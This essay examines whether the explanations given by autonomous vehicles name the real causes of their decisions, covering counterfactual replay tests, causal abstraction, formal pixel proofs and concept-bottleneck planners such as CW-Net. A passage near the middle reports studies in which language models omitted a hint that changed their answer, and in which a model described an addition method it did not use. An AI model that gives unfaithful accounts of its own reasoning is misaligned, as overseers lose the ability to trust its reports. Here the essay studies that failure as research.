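Language models readily make such links, and some prompts encourage them to. In *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) gave a model examples that encouraged it to express logical relationships that no single triple states. From two triples about membership of an organisation, it might write that both Norway and Colombia are members, which is safe because it follows from the triples. "The driver braked, so the car skidded" reads just as naturally, but separate triples for the braking and the skid don't establish that one caused the other.

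### Translating the sentence back

One way to catch unsupported claims is to turn the finished text back into triples and compare them with the originals. Wei and colleagues did this to build a test set for other programs. A language model first listed the things a text mentioned, then wrote triples about them using a fixed list of relations. Their program kept the text only if these triples exactly matched the originals, ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters. A person checked 100 of the texts and found 99 correct. Two people agreed that 75 of them sounded natural.

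An exact match is too strict for a driver's explanation, which leaves out most triples on purpose. Two separate measures are more useful:

- precision = supported claims in the text ÷ all claims in the text
- recall = selected triples that the text states ÷ all selected triples

Low precision means that the text invents things, and low recall means that it omits them. To apply the first measure to ADE's explanation of the crash, one can divide it into ten claims and look for each among the printed triples:

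| Claim | Matching triple |
|---|---|
| The car should veer | none |
| The car should slow down | none |
| The car is travelling fast | (input_data, speed, fast) |
| At this speed it can't stop suddenly | none |
| The vision system is inconsistent | (all_labels, inconsistent, negRel) |
| The lidar's claim is reasonable | (monitor, judgement, reasonable) |
| The lidar's claim is strong | none |
| The car should avoid the object | (monitor, recommend, avoid) |
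| The object is moving | (object 4, moving, True) |
| It is moving across the street | none |

Five of the ten claims have a match, so precision is 50%. The other five could still be true, and ADE may have drawn them from triples that Gilpin left out, since she describes the printed ones as "a few highlights". For example, the pedestrian in Tempe was crossing the road, and the program that interprets the lidar data describes how objects move, so an omitted triple may have supported "across the street". If that triple existed, precision would be 60%.

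The source of "veer" is harder to identify. The monitors' printed recommendations are to discount, to avoid and to proceed, and none mentions steering. The synthesizer may have combined "avoid" with the rule against sudden stops, in which case its record should contain that step. If the word came from the template instead, the program would print the same advice even with a cyclist on one side of the car and a wall on the other. An auditor would want to see the rule or the template before trusting the sentence.

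Recall depends on which facts the builder meant to include. The explanation covers 7 of the 20 printed triples, or 35%, but several of the others are bookkeeping that no driver needs. Suppose the builder had selected six facts: the car's speed and direction, the inconsistent labels, the object's size and movement, and the recommendation to avoid it. The explanation includes four of them, a recall of 67%. It omits the car's direction and the object's size, even though size is one of the three conditions that made the object a threat.

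Precision also weights every claim equally, even though a wrong "veer" is more likely to kill someone than a wrong "strong". In a moving car, the program should withhold any text with an unsupported claim and show plain, unmerged template sentences instead. Some loss of recall is acceptable, as long as the text includes everything the reader needs to act on.

Recall is easier to check automatically than precision. Priyanka and colleagues found that language models used as judges could match people's judgments about which triples were omitted, and could detect contradictions and garbled names. The models did not detect unsupported elaboration, the typical fault of prompted language models. A judge can search the text for each triple on a list, but the list does not show what might have been added.

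A fixed list of relations creates a similar gap. If the list contains "speed" and "moving" but no relation for reasons, translating "The car skidded because the driver braked" back into triples will produce two correct triples that omit the "because". The text would then score 100% for precision, even though the causal claim was never checked. The builder can fix this by adding relations such as "reasonFor" and "overrides" to the list and accepting them only where the dependency record contains the same link.

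Using only the printed triples, ADE could have generated: "The car is moving forward fast. The vision system's labels are inconsistent. The lidar monitor judged its data reasonable and recommends avoiding object 4, which is large and moving." Every claim in this version matches a printed triple, and it includes all six selected facts. It doesn't give the driver a steering direction, because none of the printed triples contains one.

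## Testing whether an explanation names the real cause

A car may give the explanation "The car braked because of the pedestrian" when its planner would have braked without the pedestrian. Checking the explaining program's triples and dependency record can't reveal this error. A planner built from a neural network leaves no readable record of its reasons, so finding the real cause requires changing something and running the planner again.

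### How a plausible explanation misses the cause

A sentence like this can be wrong about the cause in at least five ways:

1. The explainer worked from outputs alone. It had a pedestrian and a braking car, and it joined them.
2. The deciding variable has no symbol. In Tempe, Uber's software held back the brakes for one second, but none of the monitors' triples could express this. A program with that vocabulary has to cite something else.
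3. One symbol covers several internal states. "Pedestrian" may cover people on a crosswalk and people elsewhere, while the planner reacts reliably only to people on a crosswalk.
4. Two causes were each enough. The pedestrian was in the road and the light was red, and either would have made the car brake.
5. The explainer learned from what people would say. It gives the reason a human observer would give for the same scene.

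A field study in London shows how an explainer can work from outputs alone. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded a driving instructor commenting aloud as he drove. They then trained decision trees to predict the vehicle's action from the type, behaviour and position of other road users. To explain a stop, their program follows the path through the tree that led to "stop" and puts the most influential conditions on that path into words.

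The explanation is faithful to the tree, but it may not give the driver's reason for acting. The tree might predict a stop from the queue of traffic ahead when the instructor who was driving had stopped for the light beyond it. The same problem would arise if a neural network were driving, because Omeiza and colleagues set out to explain a vehicle by observing its behaviour rather than by analysing its algorithm. Human judges found the explanations of stopping and moving more plausible than those of lane changes, but they could not judge whether either kind was faithful.

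Training an explainer on people's ratings adds a bias toward stating a purpose. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people find an explanation more satisfying when it seems to state a purpose, and that apparent purpose predicted satisfaction better than anything else the study measured. An explainer trained this way would tend to write "to let the pedestrian cross", whether or not the planner contains anything corresponding to that goal.

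### Removing a pedestrian and adding one

Two measures turn the question into a count:

- necessity = how often the decision changes when someone removes the cited factor
- sufficiency = how often the decision appears when someone adds the factor

To measure necessity, a tester collects scenes in which the car braked and the explanation cited a pedestrian, edits the pedestrian out of the sensor data, and replays each scene through the same software. To measure sufficiency, the tester takes scenes in which the car drove on along a clear road and adds a pedestrian in its path.

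When the pedestrian is removed from 200 braking scenes, the car no longer brakes in 124 of them, so necessity is 124 ÷ 200 = 62%. When a pedestrian is added to 200 clear scenes, the car brakes in 170, so sufficiency is 170 ÷ 200 = 85%. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for necessity and 5 for sufficiency.

The explanation wasn't necessarily false in the other 76 braking scenes. Suppose 60 of them also had a red light. The tester can replay those with the light changed to green, and then with both changes together:

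| Pedestrian removed | Light turned green | Both changes | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | brakes | drives on | the pedestrian |
| brakes | drives on | drives on | the light |
| brakes | brakes | drives on | either one was enough |
| drives on | drives on | drives on | the two together |
| brakes | brakes | brakes | something else was enough |

Suppose that either cause was enough in 41 of the 60 scenes, the light was the cause in 15, and the car still braked after both changes in 4. The explanation was then incomplete but correct in the 41 scenes and false in the 15. The 4 scenes need more tests, as do the 16 that had no red light, because an unknown factor kept the car braking. The explanation named a real cause in at least 165 of the 200 scenes (82.5%) and a false one in at least 15 (7.5%). The necessity figure alone would have made it look much less accurate.

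Testing one factor at a time would have missed this. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem for neural networks, which is that two inputs can each be irrelevant when tested alone but critical together.

Each of the 30 scenes in which the car drove on towards an added pedestrian is a possible collision. Suppose the tester finds that the pedestrian was away from a crosswalk in 40 of the 200 clear scenes, and that 27 of the 30 failures were among those 40. The car then braked for 157 of 160 pedestrians on crosswalks (98%) but for only 13 of 40 elsewhere (33%). "Pedestrian" is too broad a symbol for what the planner responds to, and "pedestrian on a crosswalk" would be a better explanation.

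The editing itself can also change a decision, for instance by leaving a blurred patch where the pedestrian stood. To check for this, the tester should also remove an irrelevant object of about the same size, such as a litter bin. If removing bins changes the decision in 4% of scenes, editing may account for about 4 of the 62 percentage points.

*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) describes GIFT, a system that runs tests of this kind on an image classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. A program first produces counterfactual images, which are slightly altered scenes that reverse the decision. A vision-language model lists the differences within each pair of images, and a language model searches many of these lists for likely causes. The lists alone can't establish which difference changed the decision. One pair differed in nine ways, from newly parked cars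 to a brighter dashboard.

The candidates included dense traffic in the left lane, a wet road and a bright dashboard. GIFT then edits images to add or remove a candidate and measures the effect on the classifier's decisions, from 0% (no causal effect) to 100% (a perfect causal effect). Dense traffic in the left lane scored 47%. The classifier had a flaw that made it respond to obstacles on both sides of the road, even though traffic in the left lane shouldn't matter for a right turn. An explainer that gave a driver's reasons would not have mentioned the left lane.

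### Swapping the network's internal states

Editing scenes shows which inputs affect the decision, but not how the network processes them. A planner might have separate internal signals for a pedestrian and a red light, or it might merge both into a single signal for "obstacle ahead". Removing pedestrians from scenes could give the same results for both planners, although only the first has a signal that matches the word "pedestrian".

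An interchange intervention can separate the two. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it, a tester takes internal activity that the network produced for one input and swaps it in while the network processes another. The tester also needs a simple model of what the network is supposed to be doing, such as "brake if there is a pedestrian in the path or the light is red". The most informative pairs of scenes are those where the simple model predicts a surprising result:

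| Scene | Pedestrian in path | Red light | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | yes | no | brake |
| Source | no | yes | brake |
| Base, with "pedestrian" copied from the source | no | no | drive on (predicted) |

The car brakes in both original scenes. But if the tester has found the activity that represents only "pedestrian", copying it from the source scene into the base scene should make the car drive on. If the car still brakes, the copied activity may also represent the red light, or the pedestrian signal may be elsewhere.

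The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. A simple model is a faithful abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating its state into the simple model's terms gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simple model. In practice the match is approximate, so testers report interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness.

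A concept is often spread across several neurons, so distributed alignment search looks for a direction, or a few directions, in the whole list of activations at some point in the network. It rotates the list so that the concept lines up with a small number *k* of coordinates, copies those coordinates from the source, and rotates back. The search learns the rotation from many pairs of inputs while the network stays frozen. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), the standard version requires searching for the right *k* by hand.

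This method already works on large networks. Asiaee credits a 2023 study with extending it to large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to examine how Llama, Meta's language model, reasons about cyclic concepts such as months, and concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition. The size of a car's planner is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The tester needs a written hypothesis, many matched pairs of scenes, and access to the planner's activations, which a supplier may refuse.

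A high score supports the hypothesis only for the pairs tested. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) defines the score as how often the two models produce the same output after a swap, so a high score doesn't establish that every step in between matches.

The other weakness is the map that links the network's activity to the concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compares maps of increasing complexity, the most complex of which are neural networks. A sufficiently flexible map can create a match by doing the computation that the tester attributes to the planner. To guard against this, a tester can prefer a simple map, score it on scenes that weren't used to find it, and repeat the search on an untrained copy of the planner. If the untrained copy also scores well, the map itself is producing the match.

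Developers can also use swaps to train an explainer, as *CAuSE* (2025) does for programs that explain a classifier's decisions in sentences. The training rewards the explainer for responding to internal changes as the classifier does, instead of merely copying its answers.

### Proofs about pixels

Unlike replays and swaps, which cover only the cases someone tries, a proved explanation covers infinitely many cases, though only within narrow limits. The best-known system for producing proved explanations is *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), which is built on a program that can prove statements about a neural network.

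VeriX looks for a set of pixels, *A*, such that the network's answer stays the same whenever the pixels in *A* keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most a chosen amount ε. If the network estimates a quantity, such as a distance, the answer may vary within a set tolerance. The set is also minimal, meaning that for every pixel in *A*, the answer can change if that pixel, along with those outside *A*, may vary by up to ε.

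Wu and colleagues illustrate the search with an image of nine pixels:

1. The program asks the verifier whether any change to pixel 1 within ε can alter the answer. The verifier proves that none can, so pixel 1 is free to vary.
2. It asks the same about pixels 1 and 2 together, and then about 1, 2 and 3. All three are free.
3. When it adds pixel 4, the verifier finds a changed image that gets a different answer. Pixel 4 joins the explanation, and the program keeps the changed image as a counterfactual.
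4. It continues through the remaining pixels, always varying the free ones together. The final explanation is pixels 4, 5 and 8.

The program varies the free pixels together, which avoids the error of testing each one alone. But visiting the pixels in a different order can give a different minimal set as the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two valid answers, one with a single input and the other with two different inputs, so even a proof doesn't solve the problem of two sufficient causes.

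Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels. The explanations covered the painted lines, as expected, but some also included an empty area at the bottom middle of the image. The network apparently used the absence of a line there as evidence, and a log that records only what is present would have no triple for that absence.

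The proof is about pixels, so someone still has to decide whether a cluster of them amounts to "a pedestrian". The size of ε matters even more. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues allowed pixels to change by 5% for handwritten digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. The proof shows that the answer stays the same under these slight changes in brightness as long as certain pixels stay fixed. It doesn't answer the necessity question, because changes this small can't remove a pedestrian from a street.

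The same limit affects a comparison with Anchors, an older method that picks out important segments of an image without a proof. When Wu and colleagues pasted each Anchors explanation onto 1,000 other images, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. VeriX guarantees that the prediction will stay the same in 100% of cases, but only for changes within ε, and pasting in another image changes the background much more than that.

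Proofs also take a lot of computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the underlying questions are NP-complete, so no known method answers all of them quickly as networks grow. It reduces the computation by starting with a smaller, simplified version of the network. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced a faster successor, VeriX+. FAME goes further by calculating safe bounds on the combined effect of many pixels and freeing them in one step. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, which reuses work from one question to the next and separates pixels with a known counterexample from those the verifier couldn't settle in time.

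| Method | Network tested | Average time per image | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | small traffic-sign network | 854 seconds | the pixels are enough, and the set is minimal if every check finishes |
| VeriX with a quicker, less exact verifier | traffic-sign network with about 106,000 activation units | 8,770 seconds | the pixels are enough, but some may be unnecessary |
| FAME | convolutional traffic-sign network | 7.4 seconds | the pixels are enough, but some may be unnecessary |
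| FaVeX | network with 230,000 activation units and 17.2 million parameters | 4,447 seconds (digits), 6,533 seconds (small photographs) | the pixels are enough, with the unsettled ones marked |

On the same traffic-sign network, VeriX+ took 185 seconds and FAME took 7.4, but the times come from different machines and settings, so the comparison is rough. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first such explanations for a small ResNet, a deeper type of image network.

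The FaVeX figures for the largest network are averages over only three images per dataset, and the network was specially trained to be provably robust. For the digits, the explanation contained on average 457 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier had failed to settle 249 of those. As of 2026, proofs are possible for image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they take an hour or more per image and often give an explanation too large to be informative. They are far from feasible for language models with billions of parameters or for a car's full planner, which handles many images per second. A builder could still use them on a small, critical component before the car goes on the road.

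### Fluent explanations that leave out the cause

An early attempt to tie a driving network's sentences to its decisions shows that human ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a neural controller to predict acceleration and changes of course from dashboard video. The controller used an attention map, a set of weights that determines how much each region of the image contributes. A second network then wrote explanations such as "because the light is red".

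They compared "introspective" explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, with rationalisations. One introspective version used the controller's attention map directly. Another had its own map, with a penalty during training for departing from the controller's. The rationalising version received the controller's outputs but could attend to any part of the scene. Three judges rated explanations for 250 stretches of video, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it:

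| Version | Link to the controller's attention | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Introspective, own map | penalty for departing from it | 66.0% |
| Rationalising | none | 64.0% |
| Introspective, shared map | uses it directly | 62.4% |

Neighbouring rows differ by only four or five explanations, too few to rank the versions. If anything, the version with the closest link to the controller did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may attend to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could have been, and that this interfered with the network that generated the sentences.

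The training data made it hard for any version to do better. Annotators watched nearly 7,000 videos of human drivers and explained each action as a driving instructor might. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are themselves rationalisations, and that nobody could supply the controller's true reasons. The judges also assessed whether a reason suited the scene. Even the attention map is only partial evidence, because some regions inside it may have no effect on the controller's output, although regions outside it can't have any. Removing the cited object and replaying the video would have been a more direct test.

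Language models now write much more fluent explanations of their own answers, and researchers have tested them by adding a factor and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

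The design reverses the necessity test. It starts with a factor that the experimenters know changed the answer, then checks whether the explanation includes it. Someone testing a car should do the same with factors that the car's explanations never cite, such as billboards or road markings. Testing only the cited factors can show that a pedestrian affected the decision, but not that something else affected it more.

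Tracing a model's internal computation can reveal that its explanation doesn't match how it reached the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, traced which internal features contributed to the answer, and checked the result by suppressing features in the original model. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

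That description is correct arithmetic and gives the right answer, so a fact-check would find no error. The model had presumably learned it from human text, as Kim's network had learned from annotators. The tracing method's substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Predicting behaviour from a partial explanation

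A builder might reply that an explanation doesn't have to describe the real computation if it helps people predict what the machine will do. Someone who believes a calculator carries the 1 will still predict its answers correctly. Correct predictions may be all that matters to a passenger.

Asking people to predict a model's decisions in new scenes can test whether an explanation names the real cause. Zablocki reports such a study with the flawed right-turn classifier. Twenty people without explanations predicted its decisions correctly 52% of the time, and 20 others who had seen counterfactual images did so 70% of the time. Nobody in the first group noticed that obstacles on both sides affected the decision, but 65% of the second group did, as did 100% of people given GIFT's explanations.

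An explanation can help people predict a machine's behaviour even if they still get almost a third of the cases wrong. But the study's explanations came from changing the classifier's input and observing the effect, so it supports using explanations that are partial but faithful, not plausible ones that name the wrong cause.

The invented braking example shows where those would fail. Someone who believed "the car brakes because of the pedestrian" would predict braking in all 200 scenes with an added pedestrian and be right in 170. They would be right in only 13 of the 40 scenes away from crosswalks, and the pedestrian in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet their overall accuracy of 85% seems to support the builder's reply.

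This kind of error is hard to notice in ordinary driving because most pedestrians in the road are on crosswalks. Testers should therefore score predictions separately for scenes in which the cited factor appears without the factors that usually accompany it. An explanation that passes only in ordinary scenes can still help a passenger anticipate everyday braking, but it is not evidence that the car will brake for someone crossing mid-block.

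## Building the explanation into the controller

The tests in the previous section check whether a finished planner's explanations are true. A builder can make that check easier by choosing a planner whose reasons are part of its computation. Some planners search through named manoeuvres, so a program can rerun them to find out what mattered. Others pass every decision through a layer of named concepts, and some recent driving models write out a reason before they act. These designs differ in how closely the action depends on the reason.

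### A planner that a program can rerun

Stefano Albrecht and colleagues published IGP2 (Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning) in 2021. It assigns possible goals to other road users, such as leaving at the next exit, and chooses the car's own actions from a short list that includes continuing, changing lanes, turning and stopping.

Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane, approaching a junction, when another vehicle moves into that lane just ahead. IGP2 compares the vehicle's path with the best path for each goal it might have:

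P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × extra cost of the path for that goal)

The constant β sets how strictly the program assumes that drivers take the path with the lowest penalty. Suppose that β is 1 and that turning right and going straight on were equally likely beforehand. The lane change adds no penalty for a vehicle that will turn right, but adds 2 units for one that will go straight on. The weights are then 1 and about 0.14, so the probability of a right turn is 88%.

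The planner then simulates sequences of manoeuvres against these possible goals. If a turning vehicle would delay the car by 6 seconds, staying in lane has an expected delay of 0.88 × 6 = 5.3 seconds. If moving to the left-hand lane adds only 1 second, the car moves over.

Balint Gyevnar, Albrecht and colleagues later built CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), which they tested with IGP2 in simulation. When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the program works roughly as follows:

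1. It rewinds the simulation to a moment before the lane change.
2. It runs the traffic forward many times, varying what the other vehicles do and letting the planner choose again each time.
3. It finds the features that best separate the runs with a lane change from those without one, and works out which of the planner's aims the lane change served.
4. It puts the strongest results into a sentence.

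In this example, the car would usually change lanes when the vehicle ahead turned and stay in its lane when that vehicle went straight. The answer could be "The car changed lanes to reach its destination sooner, because the vehicle ahead was probably slowing down to turn right."

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, the study of apparent purpose in explanations, also has Gyevnar as its first author. In CEMA's explanations the purpose is real, because "to reach its destination sooner" corresponds to a quantity that the planner optimises. CEMA runs after the decision, as a separate program, but it reruns the planner that made the decision, so its comparison is close to the removal test from the previous section.

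This approach requires a restricted planner. Every manoeuvre has to be on the list, and the goal inference assumes that other drivers behave fairly rationally, which a lost or drunk driver may not. CEMA also needs a simulator that predicts traffic well. If the perception system has mistaken a pedestrian for a vehicle, the explanation will accurately describe a decision based on that mistake. CEMA's account of IGP2 also can't explain why a neural planner chose the same manoeuvre.

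### Replacing the last layer of a neural planner

A concept bottleneck model is still a neural network, but it computes a layer of named quantities and uses them to produce its answer. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, defines them as making predictions through intermediate concepts that people can ideally understand. *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, 2024) applied the idea to driving, with a model that learned a concept layer along with the vehicle's control commands.

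The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, adds such a layer to an existing planner. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026.

The original planner receives a list of the objects the perception system has found. One part generates several candidate trajectories, and another combines each candidate with the scene into a list of numbers. A final layer turns each list into a score for how closely the trajectory resembles human driving, and the car follows the highest-scoring trajectory. Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving.

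CW-Net replaces only the final layer of the original planner's network. A concept classifier converts the network's numbers for each trajectory into probabilities for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A scoring layer then calculates the trajectory's score from these probabilities. Kenny and colleagues trained the classifier and scoring layer together, using labelled scenes for the concepts and the original planner's choices for the scores, and left the rest of the network unchanged. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the concept training used 130 million examples.

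The published version still makes the concepts the only input to the decision. A December 2025 revision of the preprint calls them the "sole input" to the final module, and Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, gives the same account for Motional. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* attributes this property to the "principal architecture". The qualification is needed because one of the road tests used a different architecture.

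In simulations on nuPlan, a large benchmark for planners, every driving measure after the change stayed within 1% of the original planner's. This performance was competitive with the leading entries in the nuPlan challenge, although the original planner was somewhat weak at starting from a stop. Planners with such similar averages can still make different choices in rare scenes. Because the new layers drive the car, the concepts explain the new planner's choices in those scenes too, but they don't explain what the original planner would have done.

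The concept classifier was much less accurate. On scenes held back from training, its mean accuracy was 54%, its precision 23% and its recall 77%. If 100 scenes were labeled with a concept that had these rates, the classifier would report the concept in 77 of them and also in about 258 scenes without that label. Some of those 258 may be missing a label they should have, but a passenger who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" can't assume that there is one.

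### Which concept made the difference

The classifier gives each candidate trajectory its own set of concept scores, while the dashboard in the test car showed only the scores for the chosen one. This can mislead a viewer about which concept mattered. Suppose the scoring layer doubles the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts the score for "close to another vehicle":

| Trajectory | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Total |
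|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Continue | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The concept "close to another vehicle" had no effect on the car's choice to stop, because it lowered the totals for the chosen and rejected trajectories by the same amount. But the dashboard shows 90% and 80% for the two concepts, so a viewer would probably conclude that both contributed. The viewer could discover the mistake only by comparing the chosen trajectory with the rejected one.

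The scoring layer can also choose only among the trajectories it receives. If none of them swerves around an obstacle, no concept score can explain why the car didn't swerve. The reason lies in the trajectory generator, which CW-Net leaves unchanged.

### Three puzzles on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. In three situations, the display contradicted the driver's assumptions.

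In the first, the car kept stopping just before a pickup and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. The display gave the reason as "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off. This fits the display's explanation, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The car was running a variant in which the concept classifier works alongside the original scoring layer and its output is not used in the decision. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the displayed reason is why the car stopped, and the evidence for it is a correlation and one informal experiment.

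The second situation is a stronger example. The car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of speed and concept scores, so the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. This didn't prove that the stopped-vehicle score caused the braking, but in this design the concepts did feed into the decision. As far as the design guarantees, then, the explanation was true about the planner even though it was wrong about the road.

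However, CW-Net's explanation doesn't show an engineer what to fix. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the system can report a scene's resemblance to training scenes with stopped vehicles, but not why it found that resemblance. Their earlier system, PW-Net, compared the current scene with specific stored examples, which an engineer could inspect for shared features. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches.

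The third situation is the most important for safety. The car stopped for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. When the driver noticed this, they began to engage self-driving from lower speeds. Later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and was choosing trajectories that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based safety system had overruled the planner and stopped the car.

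Tomov writes of CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." The cyclist test contradicts this. A concept layer explains the planner's choice, but the car's behaviour also depends on every system that can override the planner. Explaining the stop in that test would have required a log entry from the backup system.

The low score was a useful warning, but it did not identify the fault. In their conclusion, Kenny and colleagues still suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists or that the training method may have worked poorly. Either problem would need a different repair from adding the missing input. A low score could also mean that the planner was responding to the cyclist through some other concept, and only the later analysis showed that it was ignoring the cyclist.

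### What people learned from the display

An online study with 120 participants reproduced the three situations. One group saw the CW-Net explanation and the other a generic one, and both rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken assumption. The mean rating was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference (1.58 standard deviations).

This shows that the explanations changed people's minds. It is weaker evidence that people understood the planner, because a false explanation naming another plausible cause might also have made them doubt the driver. A third group given deliberately wrong explanations would have helped separate these effects, as it would have with Gilpin's raters.

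The published version adds studies of prediction, which are more informative. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 other people. Another analysed results from 99 participants and compared the concept display with information about speed and steering. Participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. The Czech news report *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* (Centrum.cz) adds that the benefit was largest where the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition.

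The recordings for the 99-person study came from public roads in Las Vegas, but a person was driving the car. The study is therefore evidence about people's predictions, not about how the planner performs in traffic. No one has shown that the display prevents crashes. According to the project's page, CW-Net is a proof of concept tested in few scenarios with one type of planner, and drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

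### Scores that carry more than their names

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the scoring layer receives only the concepts. This is a strong guarantee about the concepts' numerical values, but a person reading the explanation sees their names, and a value can carry information that its name does not convey.

Suppose a planner has one concept, "pedestrian ahead". When a pedestrian is present, the classifier gives it 0.91 if the light is green and 0.97 if the light is red. Both round to "yes". But if the scoring layer has learned to brake only above 0.95, the car brakes when the light is red and drives on towards the pedestrian when it is green. At the red light, the display would read "pedestrian ahead, 97%". That score did cause the braking, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the car braked for the pedestrian, when the red light made the difference.

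Learned concept scores can encode information beyond the concepts themselves, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* and concluded that it makes the interpretation of the final prediction misleading. They tested three remedies: training the concept classifier without access to the final task, so that training does not reward it for encoding extra information useful for that task; adding unnamed dimensions to hold the extra information; and concept whitening, which tries to keep the concepts separate from one another. None of them fully solved the problem.

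Two features of CW-Net make leakage more likely. It passes probabilities to the scoring layer instead of yes-or-no values, and it trains the classifier and the scoring layer together. A classifier with 23% precision feeds a planner that drives within 1% of the original, which is surprising if the scoring layer receives only the information the names describe. Leakage would explain this result, because the probabilities could carry much of the information the original planner used. The result could also occur without leakage if the classifier makes the same error for every candidate trajectory, because the error then cancels out when the planner compares them, as it did for "close to another vehicle" in the table above.

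A builder can test whether the planner relies on extra information in the concept scores by rounding them to 0 or 1 and rerunning the same scenes. If the planner chooses the same trajectories, it needed little more than which concepts were present. A large change is harder to interpret because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, and a planner should treat a 55% chance of a pedestrian differently from a 99% chance. Models that accept only yes-or-no concepts prevent the scores from carrying this extra information, but they often predict less accurately.

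Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe concept bottleneck models as promising for high-risk uses but still known for leakage, in which they exploit unintended information. Several newer designs try to improve on them. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) arranges the concepts in a causal structure, learned from data and from background knowledge such as scientific papers. Its experiments suggest that the model then responds better when someone changes a concept by hand, with no loss of accuracy. In a car, switching off "approaching stopped vehicle" should probably also lower "close to another vehicle", but an ordinary concept layer doesn't represent that link. The causal structure doesn't by itself remove extra information from the concepts' scores.

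*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The model must detect its concepts properly, and each concept's score must encode only the intended meaning. The paper criticises earlier work for treating these as separate problems, and adds a training penalty for leakage, which occurs when a score encodes anything beyond that meaning. By this standard, CW-Net falls short on the first condition and has not yet been shown to meet the second.

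The opposite approach is to accept that the list of concepts is incomplete and add an unnamed channel that bypasses it. This can recover accuracy, but the scoring layer may then use the channel even for information that a concept already covers. For a car whose decisions must be explained, it may be better to leave out the channel and accept a small loss of accuracy in simulation, provided that the missing concept isn't critical to safety, as "cyclist" would be.

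A concept's name can also be wrong without any leakage, because the classifier learns whatever the scenes with that label have in common. If most scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" showed approaches to junctions, the classifier may have learned something closer to "approaching a junction". That would cause phantom stops on an empty road, and the display would look the same as it did beside the cone. This can be tested by changing one feature of the scene at a time, as in the previous section.

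### Models that write a reason before acting

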